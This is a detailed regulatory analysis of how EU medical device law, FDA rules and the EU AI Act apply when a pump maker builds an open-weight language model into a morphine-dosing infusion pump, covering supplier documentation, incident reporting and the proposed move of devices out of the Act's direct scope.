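The main weakness is in the review of known faults. The standard requires the maker to evaluate the fault list that the supplier publishes. If the model's developer publishes no list, the maker can complete this step without learning anything. Undisclosed training data doesn't block the procedure either, since it is designed for software of "unknown provenance" (SOUP). A pump maker could therefore produce a complete set of SOUP documents without knowing whether the model learned a wrong morphine conversion from a web page.

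The standard divides software into items, so a maker can document its own code fully and treat a downloaded library as SOUP. Fine-tuning makes this division difficult because it changes the downloaded weights themselves, producing a file that is partly the maker's work and partly the original developer's, with no boundary between them. The safest approach is to keep full records of the fine-tuning and treat the whole file as untrusted.

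Carra and colleagues take a stricter view of the law, writing that regulatory requirements apply to the entire development of a device, including the stage before anyone adapted the model to medicine. General-purpose developers probably did not follow device rules at that stage, and their records may not be public. Taken literally, this view would rule out most open models, as well as many ordinary operating systems and libraries that device makers use under the procedure for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The more practical question is how much extra evidence a notified body will demand when the SOUP component sets the dose.

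IEC 62304 is useful in the most dangerous cases because it requires a manufacturer to assume that its software will fail, and to consider what harm would follow, when deciding how strictly to control that software. The manufacturer can take into account protection outside the software. For example, a separate circuit that stops a pump above a set rate works even if nobody understands why the model set the rate too high.

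### Does a general-purpose model fit device risk management?

Under medical device law, a manufacturer is expected to state the intended use, identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks, and watch for new ones after sale. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt) argues that a language model creates problems at each of these steps.

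The wording of a question can change what a medical device is for. For example, a program might let a general practitioner upload a chest X-ray and ask about suspected lung cancer. Another doctor might ask it to rule out a lung abscess. If the program answers, its use has expanded from lung cancer to lung disease in general, although the maker never decided to expand it.

Estimating risk is also difficult. Suppose the model sometimes invents symptoms that are not in the patient's notes. The device manufacturer may not be able to say how often this happens, so it may have to rank the risk by severity alone. Assuming the worst outcome every time makes the product look unusable, but if the manufacturer accepts invention as normal for language models, it may underestimate the danger. Training the model on human feedback helps with obvious falsehoods, but it helps less when the model accurately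 describes pneumonia in a patient who does not have it.

Diabettech reports two tests of whether AI models give consistent answers. In the first, a vision model was sent the same photograph of paella 500 times, with the randomness turned right down, and its carbohydrate estimates ranged from 55 to 484 grams. In the second, the tester submitted his own diabetes records, in a carefully structured file, 490 times across eleven models. The models read the figures almost perfectly but disagreed about what to do. One suggested 14 different values for his insulin sensitivity, ranging from 30 to 180, when his current setting was 56. These tests cover one person's data and can't give a general error rate, but they show that a model's accuracy in reading its input is little evidence that its recommendations are stable.

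OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025), written by a consultant who helped certify an early AI device for breast screening, treats a language model as another form of machine learning. Under this approach, the manufacturer freezes the weights, tests the model on a fixed set of cases, and counts any change to the weights as a new product release.

Freezing the weights addresses part of the academic argument. Onitiu and colleagues worry that a model may learn new uses after release, but a frozen model can only respond to its current input and does not retain anything in its weights. A narrow design addresses another part. The pump can send the model a few fixed fields, such as the drug, body weight and breathing rate, and reject any reply that is not a number in the expected format, so a nurse cannot ask the model about a lung abscess.

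Even if the model recommended no dangerous doses in 30,000 realistic test cases, its rate of dangerous errors could still be about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet of pumps making a million dosing decisions a year would produce about 100 dangerous recommendations annually. Testing the whole device, including its independent dose limit, matters more here than another round of tests on the model.

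The objection from Onitiu and colleagues is therefore strong for an open-ended clinical assistant and weaker for a pump with a narrow task. But the narrower the task, the less reason there is to use a general-purpose model. UpDoc, the insulin app, already keeps its dosing in a locked algorithm. If a company lets the model choose the dose, a notified body will probably ask why it didn't use a formula instead.

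Auditors disagree about how much control a manufacturer needs over the model. When OpenRegulatory's founder asked a senior person at a notified body about models accessed through an API, that person objected that the supplier could change the weights, shorten the answers or end the relationship. A downloaded model avoids all three problems. Some auditors later told him that they would treat an outside model like any other software library. Others insisted that the manufacturer must control the whole development process. An open-weight model would also fail that standard, because the pump maker did not control its original training.

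These were informal, anonymous conversations, so they don't establish what any notified body will do. The founder also points out that self-hosting can make a device less safe, because models that a company can host itself tend to perform worse than the best closed ones, and a small manufacturer may run its own servers less reliably than a large AI company.

### How FDA treats a downloaded model

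The US statute includes components in its definition of a device, so FDA has more authority over parts made for medical use than its usual practice suggests. Its regulations exempt component makers from registering with the agency if they have no other reason to register. They also exempt makers of general-purpose articles that they do not label or promote for medical uses. The second exemption better fits the developer of a general model, because the developer did not make the model for a device. A company that packaged its weights as a ready-to-use dosing module for hospital pumps could not safely rely on either exemption.

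FDA's quality rules apply to makers of finished devices but not to component makers, though FDA encourages component makers to follow them where appropriate. Since 2 February 2026, the rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems. The standard's purchasing controls require the pump maker to choose suppliers according to the risk, specify what it needs, and verify what it receives. Where applicable, it should also have a written agreement that the supplier will give notice of changes. FDA's earlier rules covered parts that a company "otherwise received" as well as those it bought, and the new rules probably also cover a model downloaded for free.

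The lack of an agreement with the model's developer matters little when the developer changes the model, because the manufacturer's own copy stays the same. But a contracted supplier might also notify the manufacturer when it finds a fault, while an open-weight developer may just release a new version.

FDA has separate guidance on off-the-shelf software, meaning generally available software whose life cycle the device maker cannot fully control. The device maker remains responsible for safety and performance. It should describe the software, explain why it is suitable, test it and analyse its hazards. If a failure could cause death or serious injury, FDA also recommends an audit of the original developer's methods and a plan for when that developer ends support. FDA advises that unaudited software may be unsuitable if serious risk remains after other precautions.

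That advice is a more direct obstacle for the pump maker than anything in the SOUP procedure, because an open-weight developer has little reason to let an unrelated company audit its training. The pump maker's best argument would be that the pump's dose limit and alarms reduce the remaining risk enough, whatever the model does.

FDA's guidance on AI is less settled. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks companies that use a pre-trained model to explain how they obtained it and to specify the data used in pre-training. Most companies using open-weight models could explain only how they obtained them. Guidance does not bind companies, but failing to specify the data could slow a review. FDA held an advisory committee meeting on generative AI in November 2024, and its August 2026 discussion paper on the subject creates no new duties for model developers.

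### Updating the model after approval

If the developer releases a better or safer version of the model, the pump manufacturer can't simply install it on pumps in hospitals. For a class III device in the EU, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. OpenRegulatory reports that notified bodies often let manufacturers release retrained weights without a new review if the change is small and test results improve. That experience comes from products below class III, and OpenRegulatory treats switching to a new model as a riskier change.

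In the US, a manufacturer can get some changes to a device approved in advance. It submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the effect on risk. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan.

This works well for periodic fine-tuning on new hospital data with a fixed pass mark, but badly for the developer's next model, because the pump maker doesn't know how that model will differ. Carra and colleagues raise a similar doubt, noting that retraining a language model often involves larger datasets and a significantly different architecture. A plan that let the maker install "any improved version" would leave FDA with little to review.

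A known fault may therefore stay in the pumps after a corrected model is online. The maker can reduce the danger more quickly without replacing the model, for example by lowering the dose ceiling or telling hospitals to switch off automatic dosing. In urgent cases, EU rules let the maker do this before reporting it to the authorities.

### After the overdose in case A

Once the hospital tells the pump maker about the overdose, the maker has to report it before anyone knows whether the original model was at fault. Under the Medical Device Regulation, it must report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health as soon as it suspects a link with the device, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 15 days for other serious incidents and two days for a serious threat to public health. If the maker is unsure whether an incident qualifies, it must still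 report it, but it can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. If the pump were on sale in the US, the FDA's usual limit would be 30 days, or five working days when the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

The manufacturer then investigates, and must inform the authorities before altering the pump in any way that could affect later analysis. For an AI device, such changes should include overwriting the weights or deleting logs. The national authority supervises the investigation and can start an independent one, which gives the patient some protection when a manufacturer is examining its own mistake.

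Even if the investigation finds that the fault was in the original download, the authority can still require the pump maker to correct or recall its pumps, and the maker must warn its customers. Device law gives the authority no similar power over the model developer, which the regulation does not cover. The developer's duties under the EU AI Act are separate.

Other manufacturers may have built the same model into their devices. The pump maker's safety notice is meant to be public, and the Commission must look for patterns in incident reports. But device law does not expressly require the pump maker to alert the model developer or other companies that use the same model. If the notices don't name the model, a fault in it could look like several unrelated faults.

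The patient can also ask a national authority for help getting the manufacturer's documents. The authority must help if it has reason to believe that the device caused harm, subject to limits such as data protection and trade secrets. The patient could then get the pump maker's test results and risk analysis, but not the developer's training records if the pump maker never had them.

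## What does the EU AI Act require of each party?

Medical device law places no duties on the model developer, but the EU AI Act has rules for both the developer and the pump maker. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to whoever publishes them. Its rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that sells the finished device and, with lighter duties, to the hospital that uses it. However, an open licence exempts many developers from having to explain the model to companies that build on it, the duty that would help a device maker most.

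The Act calls both companies "providers". Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. In case A, the developer is the provider of a model, since a weights file alone is not an AI system. The pump maker is the provider of an AI system, which is the model together with the software that feeds it information and acts on its answers.

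The two sets of rules also start at different times. Those for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into medical devices. The pump maker therefore has time to prepare, but a separate proposal to remove medical devices from the Act's direct application could still change the requirements it must meet.

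### When a device counts as high-risk

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 6*) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale.

For medical devices, the device's class usually determines whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act. According to MDCG 2025-6, the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on how the Act and device law fit together, AI in devices of class IIa, IIb or III meets the outside-assessment condition, while AI in most class I devices does not. The pump will almost certainly be in class IIb or III. Being high-risk under the Act does not move a device into a higher medical class.

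The model in the pump must also be a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus, narrowed that term to parts whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. A dosing model qualifies because its failure could kill someone, even though its purpose is treatment. AI that only makes a product more convenient does not qualify, so a language model that translated the pump's help pages would probably be excluded unless it also translated the alarms.

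A device that a hospital builds only for its own patients does not need assessment by a notified body, so under MDCG's reading its AI is not high-risk. The hospital could fine-tune the same open model, use it to set the same morphine doses and avoid most of the obligations described below, though the patient would be in no less danger. MDCG promised more guidance on such devices because of the risks.

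The Commission has also drafted guidelines on what counts as high-risk and took comments on them until 23 July 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft's interpretation of the outside-assessment condition is broad and covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed.

If a maker lawfully sells at least one pump of a given type before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling identical pumps without meeting the high-risk rules, as Cuatrecasas explains. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. Replacing the AI model with a newer one would probably count as such a change, so a maker has a reason to keep an old model in its pumps even when a safer one is available.

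### What the developer owes to companies that build on its model

The developer's duties depend on whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test, which its *General FAQ* repeats. Under this test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. This exceeds the threshold, even though the model is small by current standards and might fit in a medical device.

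Article 53 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- Keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, for the authorities to see on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do and to meet their own obligations.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

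The pump maker would most want the information meant for companies building on the model. An annex to the Act sets its minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the format and maximum size of its inputs, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it. This would give the maker's risk analysis much better material than a model card with a few test scores, though it would not reveal whether the model had learned a wrong morphine conversion.

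Article 53(2) removes this duty and the duty to keep documentation for the authorities if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary describes the sources only broadly, so it can help a publisher looking for its own articles but is of limited use to someone checking drug doses.

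The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. These are the most powerful models, whose failures or misuse could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, almost fourteen times the number used to train the small model above. Developers of these models must also notify the Commission and take steps to keep them safe and secure.

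### Which licences qualify

Under the 2025 guidelines, a model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without payment. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or demands a separate agreement from companies with more than a certain number of users.

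OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with none of these restrictions. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, so Llama 3 does not appear to qualify, although its weights are open.

The guidelines allow a developer to keep the exemption while forbidding uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate between users. It is unclear whether a ban on all use in medical devices would meet these conditions. A ban on unsupervised drug dosing would be easier to defend.

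A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. Requiring users to buy support or another service to make the model work counts as charging, and so does taking their personal data in exchange for access. A developer can sell optional extras, such as a hosted version or technical help, and remain exempt for the weights it gives away, as long as people who pay nothing can still use those weights fully.

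Oddly, a device maker that builds on Llama 3 is probably entitled to documentation from Meta, while one that builds on a model with a freer licence may be entitled to nothing. Defenders of the exemption can reply that a fully open model's behaviour is easier to inspect, but its training data is not, since the Act does not require the developer to publish it.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists several other open-source exemptions, including two that affect the pump maker. Article 54(6) spares an exempt developer outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it, so the pump maker may have no EU representative to contact. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the whole Act unless someone sells them as high-risk systems, so the pump maker can't use its model's licence to escape its own duties. Product liability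 law has a separate open-source exemption with different conditions.

### Does fine-tuning make the pump maker a model provider?

A company that modifies a general-purpose model enough becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties under Article 53. The Commission's threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, as BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains.

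The pump maker's fine-tuning will fall far below the threshold. For the model with 8 billion parameters, one third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If the maker fine-tunes on 100,000 dosing cases of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 150 million tokens. That takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the maker would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. Developers often keep their training figures secret, and for an ordinary model the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, which is still thousands of times more than the maker would use.

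The threshold measures the effort that goes into modifying a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples could teach the model to multiply doses by ten. The Act deals with that danger through the pump maker's duties for the finished device, so the maker gains little by staying under the threshold. Companies further down the chain lose out, because a volunteer who compresses or lightly fine-tunes a model and posts the new version does not become a model provider and has no duty under Article 53 to document it.

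The pump maker could also become a model provider if the model's developer excludes the EU in its licence terms, as some do. If the exclusion is clear, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the one that put the model on the market. The pump maker would then take on the provider's duties for a model it did not train, and might also breach the licence. It should check for such a clause before writing any code.

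### What the pump maker must do

Article 25 makes the manufacturer of a regulated product the provider of any high-risk safety component sold with the product under the manufacturer's name. This changes little in case A, because the pump maker built the AI system itself. It matters more if the maker buys a finished dosing module from another firm, because the maker is still the provider and can't tell the regulator to hold the supplier responsible instead.

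Anyone else who later puts their own name on the pump or makes a substantial modification to it becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A hospital that replaced the pump's model weights with its own fine-tuned version would probably be making a substantial modification. MDCG confirms that changes the maker planned and the notified body assessed at the start do not count as substantial.

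The provider's duties for a high-risk system overlap heavily with device law, and MDCG encourages manufacturers to combine the two. The pump maker can keep one quality system and one technical file, and the notified body checks the AI requirements during the ordinary device assessment. Notified bodies that want to keep doing this work have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act as well. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that some of the provider's duties can be removed.

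**Risk management.** Device makers already have to find and reduce hazards throughout a product's life. The AI Act requires them to do the same for risks to fundamental rights, such as the risk that a model gives women too little pain relief because they were under-represented in its training data.

The Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the patients and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker can meet this requirement for its own dosing cases. It is much less clear whether the requirement also covers the trillions of tokens used to train the original model. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which plainly describes the developer's data. But no one could show that a large part of the web is free of errors or representative of surgical patients. A notified body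 will probably have to accept good evidence on the fine-tuning and test data instead, along with evidence on how the finished pump performs for different groups of patients.

**Logging.** The system must record events automatically throughout its life, so that the maker and the authorities can trace a problem. An open model is an advantage here because the pump maker runs it and can record every input, raw output and setting. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company using a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs.

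The Act requires human oversight, so staff must be able to understand what the system is doing and step in. MDCG adds that the design should include limits that the system cannot override. A fixed dose ceiling is one such limit. MDCG also warns that intervention is not always safe, since a surgeon who stops an autonomous robot halfway through a critical step might leave the patient worse off. For the pump, the maker might let a nurse reject a proposed dose but not switch off the ceiling.

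The Act also has requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the pump is in use, the maker must monitor how it performs and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. MDCG calls this the main addition to the monitoring that device law already requires. For instance, a pump that takes its readings from an AI-based breathing monitor could give an overdose if those readings are wrong.

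### The written agreement with a stranger

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. People who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but only for components "other than general-purpose AI models".

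The volunteers behind an open mathematics library therefore don't have to sign an agreement with the pump maker. The developer of the pump's language model apparently does, even though Article 53(2) exempts it from documenting the model for the pump maker.

| What the developer published | Information for integrators under Article 53 | Written agreement under Article 25(4), on its wording |
|---|---|---|
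| A narrow model under an open-source licence | Not required | Not required |
| A general-purpose model under an open-source licence, without systemic risk | Not required | Required |
| A general-purpose model whose licence restricts use too much to qualify as open source | Required | Required |
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk, under any licence | Required | Required |

The provisions can be read so that they don't conflict. Article 53(2) exempts open developers from a standing duty to prepare documents for anyone who might build on the model, while Article 25(4) covers only the help that the maker of a particular high-risk device needs. On this reading, an open developer would owe nothing until such a maker asked. Recital 89, in the Act's explanatory introduction, makes the same distinction between general-purpose models and other open components. When the EU rewrote Article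 25(4) in July 2026, it added AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement and kept the exclusion of general-purpose models, so the exclusion is unlikely to be an oversight.

This requirement is hard to carry out. If one in 100,000 of gpt-oss-120b's roughly three million monthly downloads led to a high-risk product, OpenAI would have to negotiate 30 agreements a month with companies it did not know. A university group with a popular model would probably not respond to requests for such agreements.

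Schnurr, whose paper for the think tank CERRE is the most detailed commentary on the provision, accepts that its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. But he argues that the duty should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the device maker concerning the high-risk system. A provider can't make an agreement with a company it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know it is using the provider's product. He also worries that rules meant for dangerous products would otherwise spread to ordinary digital services. Under his approach, the developer in case A would owe the pump maker nothing, because clicking to accept a general licence might create a contract, but not one concerning the pump.

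Schnurr thinks suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it, or marketed the model for it. Article 25(2) already gives a similar opt-out to companies whose finished AI system someone else turns into a high-risk one. Companies that don't opt out must provide documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. These would be very useful to the pump maker, but the paragraph covers AI systems, and the developer published only a model.

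Schnurr's proposal is workable, but it fits the Act's wording poorly. If the duty applied only to suppliers with a contract about the device, people who post components for anyone to download would rarely have needed an exemption, and there would have been little reason to deny one to general-purpose models. His paper also recommends how authorities should apply the Act rather than describing settled law. Microsoft and other companies that could be suppliers supported CERRE's project, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

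The literal reading is stronger based on the text alone, but an authority seems very unlikely to enforce it against a developer that has never heard of the pump. No court has ruled on the question because the high-risk rules are not yet in force.

The pump maker can't wait for an answer, because Article 25(4) binds both the maker and its supplier. If the literal reading is right, a maker without an agreement could be in breach, however well it tested the pump. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms for these agreements, which would help a maker whose supplier is willing to sign.

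### What a maker can do without an agreement

The easiest step for a device maker is to ask the model's provider for information. Schnurr suggests that a legitimate request should concern information the maker needs for a specific duty under the Act, and that the case for an answer grows with the model's influence on the device's risks. A specific question, such as "Did you test the model on drug calculations, and where did it fail?", is better than a demand for all training records. If the provider doesn't reply, the maker can still show a notified body that it asked.

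The pump maker can also consider documentation when choosing a model. Some exempt developers publish good documentation voluntarily. A model under a more restrictive licence may come with a legal right to documentation, if the licence permits the maker's use. The maker could also get the model from a company that hosts or adapts open models and will sign an agreement. Schnurr generally prefers this arrangement, in which each company deals with its direct supplier, which in turn asks the one above it. But an intermediary that also just downloaded the weights knows no more about their training than the pump maker does.

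For the rest, the maker has to rely on its own evidence. Schnurr points out that a provider can in principle test the final system's performance independently, so accuracy is the easiest requirement to meet without the developer's help. Having the weights makes these tests more thorough, but testing is a slow way to find rare triggers that the developer may already know about. The data requirement is the hardest to meet, because testing cannot show where the training text came from or how the developer cleaned it.

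Because no supplier is required to warn the pump maker of faults, the pump maker should also assign someone to monitor the developer's announcements, the repository and other users' reports. Schnurr suggests an industry database of AI incidents, like those in aviation, which would help makers that use the same model but have no other connection.

An independent dose limit makes the unanswered questions about the model's training matter less, but it doesn't prevent errors below the limit, such as a dose too small to control the patient's pain.

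### What the hospital must do

Under Article 26, the hospital, as the deployer, must use the pump according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A well-trained nurse who needs a doctor's signature to override the pump might still lack that authority. Where the hospital controls the input data, such as body weight from its own records, it must make sure that the data is relevant and representative enough for the pump's purpose.

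The hospital must also monitor the pump. If it has reason to think the pump could be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the pump and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the maker immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A patient may take longer than that to find a lawyer, so a careful hospital would keep the logs of any suspected overdose longer.

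None of this requires the hospital to investigate the model or contact its developer. Article 26 also doesn't require the hospital to tell the patient that an AI system is setting the dose, because that duty covers a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not AI that is high-risk because it is in a regulated product. The hospital's duties under Article 26 start on 2 August 2028, as do the pump maker's duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The hospital already has a weaker obligation to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee any particular level.

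### The overdose in case A, now and after August 2028

If the overdose happens in December 2026, the high-risk rules add nothing to the pump maker's obligations, and the hospital has no duties yet under Article 26. The developer is the only one of the three with substantial AI Act duties in force. If its licence qualifies and the model poses no systemic risk, these duties are limited to the copyright policy, the training summary and cooperation with the authorities. The developer could meet all of them even if its model miscalculates morphine doses.

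Suppose instead that the maker launches the pump in 2029. An authority can then ask for its risk analysis, data records and logs, and can check whether the oversight features worked and whether the nurse was trained and authorised to stop the dose. The maker has to report the overdose only once, through the medical device reporting system, because the AI Act's incident reports for medical devices cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

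The developer's duty to cooperate matters more at this stage than the text of the Act suggests. Article 53(3) requires providers of general-purpose models to cooperate as necessary with the Commission and national authorities, and the open-source exemption does not remove this duty. Device law gives authorities no similar way to reach the developer. The Commission could therefore ask the developer questions that the pump maker has no contractual right to ask. But an exempt developer did not have to write the technical documentation, so its answers may depend on the records it kept. The patient might never see those answers, because the Act protects trade secrets and confidential information.

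## Will medical devices stay directly under the AI Act?

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply directly to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 unless the EU changes the law first. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a change under which device law would set almost all the rules for the AI in the pump in case A. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the wider reform containing this proposal on 3 December 2026, but a committee vote does not change anyone's duties.

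### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the Act lists the EU product laws under which AI can count as high-risk. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products, in addition to the requirements of the product's own law. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and civil aviation. AI in these products can also be high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts it from nearly all of the Act's high-risk duties. The EU has to write its AI requirements into the law for that product instead.

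Those requirements are based on Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover the AI system itself, including its data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. According to the explanatory introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Section B laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course", with no date set. If pumps moved to Section B before device law included a logging rule, the pump maker would have no AI-specific duty to keep logs.

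### Why devices are still in Section A

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules, nearly moved medical devices to Section B. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the European trade association MedTech Europe, describes the negotiations. The Commission wanted to delay the rules but keep them directly applicable. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted device makers to follow both laws in parallel. Parliament wanted product law to handle the AI requirements, and in March 2026 it voted to move every law in Section A to Section B, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN.

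The Council's position on devices prevailed in a deal reached on 7 May. Machinery, however, moved to Section B, which MedTech Europe attributes to sustained pressure from Germany. Parliament accepted the compromise in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its March position on devices, which the full Parliament had voted for, therefore never became law.

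Device makers did get one concession, which lets the Commission limit a duty under the AI Act where a product's own law already gives equal protection to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. Each act must name the products and duties it covers and cannot reduce protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to comply with both laws until the Commission adopts such limits.

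This power could help the pump maker with risk management, where the two laws overlap. It could not remove the hospital's duty to keep the pump's logs, because device law has no equivalent duty. A move to Section B would remove the duty even without an equivalent.

### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, would revise the Medical Device Regulation and move it to Section B. The Commission argues that overlapping requirements could stifle innovation. Where needed, the Commission "may" add AI requirements to device law, "taking into account" Articles 8 to 15. Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI in devices would still need the AI expertise the Act requires.

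Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* predicts that the Commission will use this route to put significant parts of the AI Act into device law's general safety requirements and into common specifications, which are detailed technical rules for manufacturers. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD expects the same. Both may well be right, but the words "may" and "taking into account" leave the Commission free to add less than the Act contains, or to add it later.

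The same proposal would loosen several of the checks that device law applies to the pump:

- If the pump is in class IIb, its clinical assessment would no longer go to an expert panel. The proposal specifically removes class IIb devices that deliver medicines from this procedure.
- The notified body would examine the technical file of one representative device in a category or group of class IIb devices. It would look at more files during later surveillance only if safety data raised concerns.
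- Audits could take place every two years instead of every year if there were no safety issues, and unannounced visits would need a specific cause.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years, though the notified body would review them periodically.

A class III pump would still need a full examination of its technical file. However, the Commission wants to adjust the classification rule for software, which would move some products to a lower class.

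One change would help manufacturers that use open-weight models by letting them agree with the notified body on a predetermined change control plan, like the FDA's. Such a plan would suit periodic fine-tuning better than a switch to the developer's next model.

### The committee vote and the member states

*EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. That warning suggests the committee kept the move to Section B in some form.

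The committee's text is a step towards Parliament's negotiating position. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*. Parliament and the Council must then agree on and adopt a single text. If they have not finished by August 2028, the Act's high-risk rules will start to apply directly to devices, unless the EU postpones them again.

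The member states seem more open to the move than they were during the Omnibus negotiations. According to the June progress report, several delegations, though not necessarily a majority, supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, and some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. On 8 December the Council adopted its general approach, the position it takes into negotiations with Parliament. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned the same day that this position would lower AI safety requirements. Some version of the change now looks more likely than it did in May, when the Council resisted it.

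A maker planning to launch a pump in 2029 can prepare for either result, because it will probably need good test data, logs and a way for nurses to intervene whichever law requires them. Taylor Wessing recommends building these into the maker's existing quality system and device file instead of creating separate AI documents.

### Would the move cut duplication or safety?

MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements, so a second set adds paperwork and delays patients' access to new technology without making devices safer. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE objects to "double conformity assessment" and estimates that the machinery exemption will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. It gives no equivalent figure for medical device makers, whose costs could be quite different.

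"Double assessment" also overstates the problem for devices, since a single notified body assessment covers both sets of requirements. A shortage of assessors is a more serious worry. The Commission counted 51 notified bodies for medical devices in the EU in December 2025. The move to Section B would spare them a separate application for designation under the AI Act, but they would still have to find AI experts.

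MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defended Parliament's earlier version of the move on the grounds that human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging would all remain. All five come from Articles 8 to 15. The duties of suppliers and hospitals come from a later part of the Act and are missing from both this list and the Commission's explanation of its own proposal.

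Opponents doubt that the safeguards would arrive on time. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that the shift would delay protection and create legal uncertainty while hospitals are already using AI to diagnose and treat patients. In July 2026 six organisations sent the Commission a joint letter, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC. MLex's *AI medical devices shouldn't be removed from EU AI law's scope* (2026) reports that the signatories, who represent consumers, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals, digital rights groups and standards bodies, called the proposal an unacceptable rollback. The hospitals' representatives opposed the move even though it would free hospitals from the Act's duties for high-risk devices.

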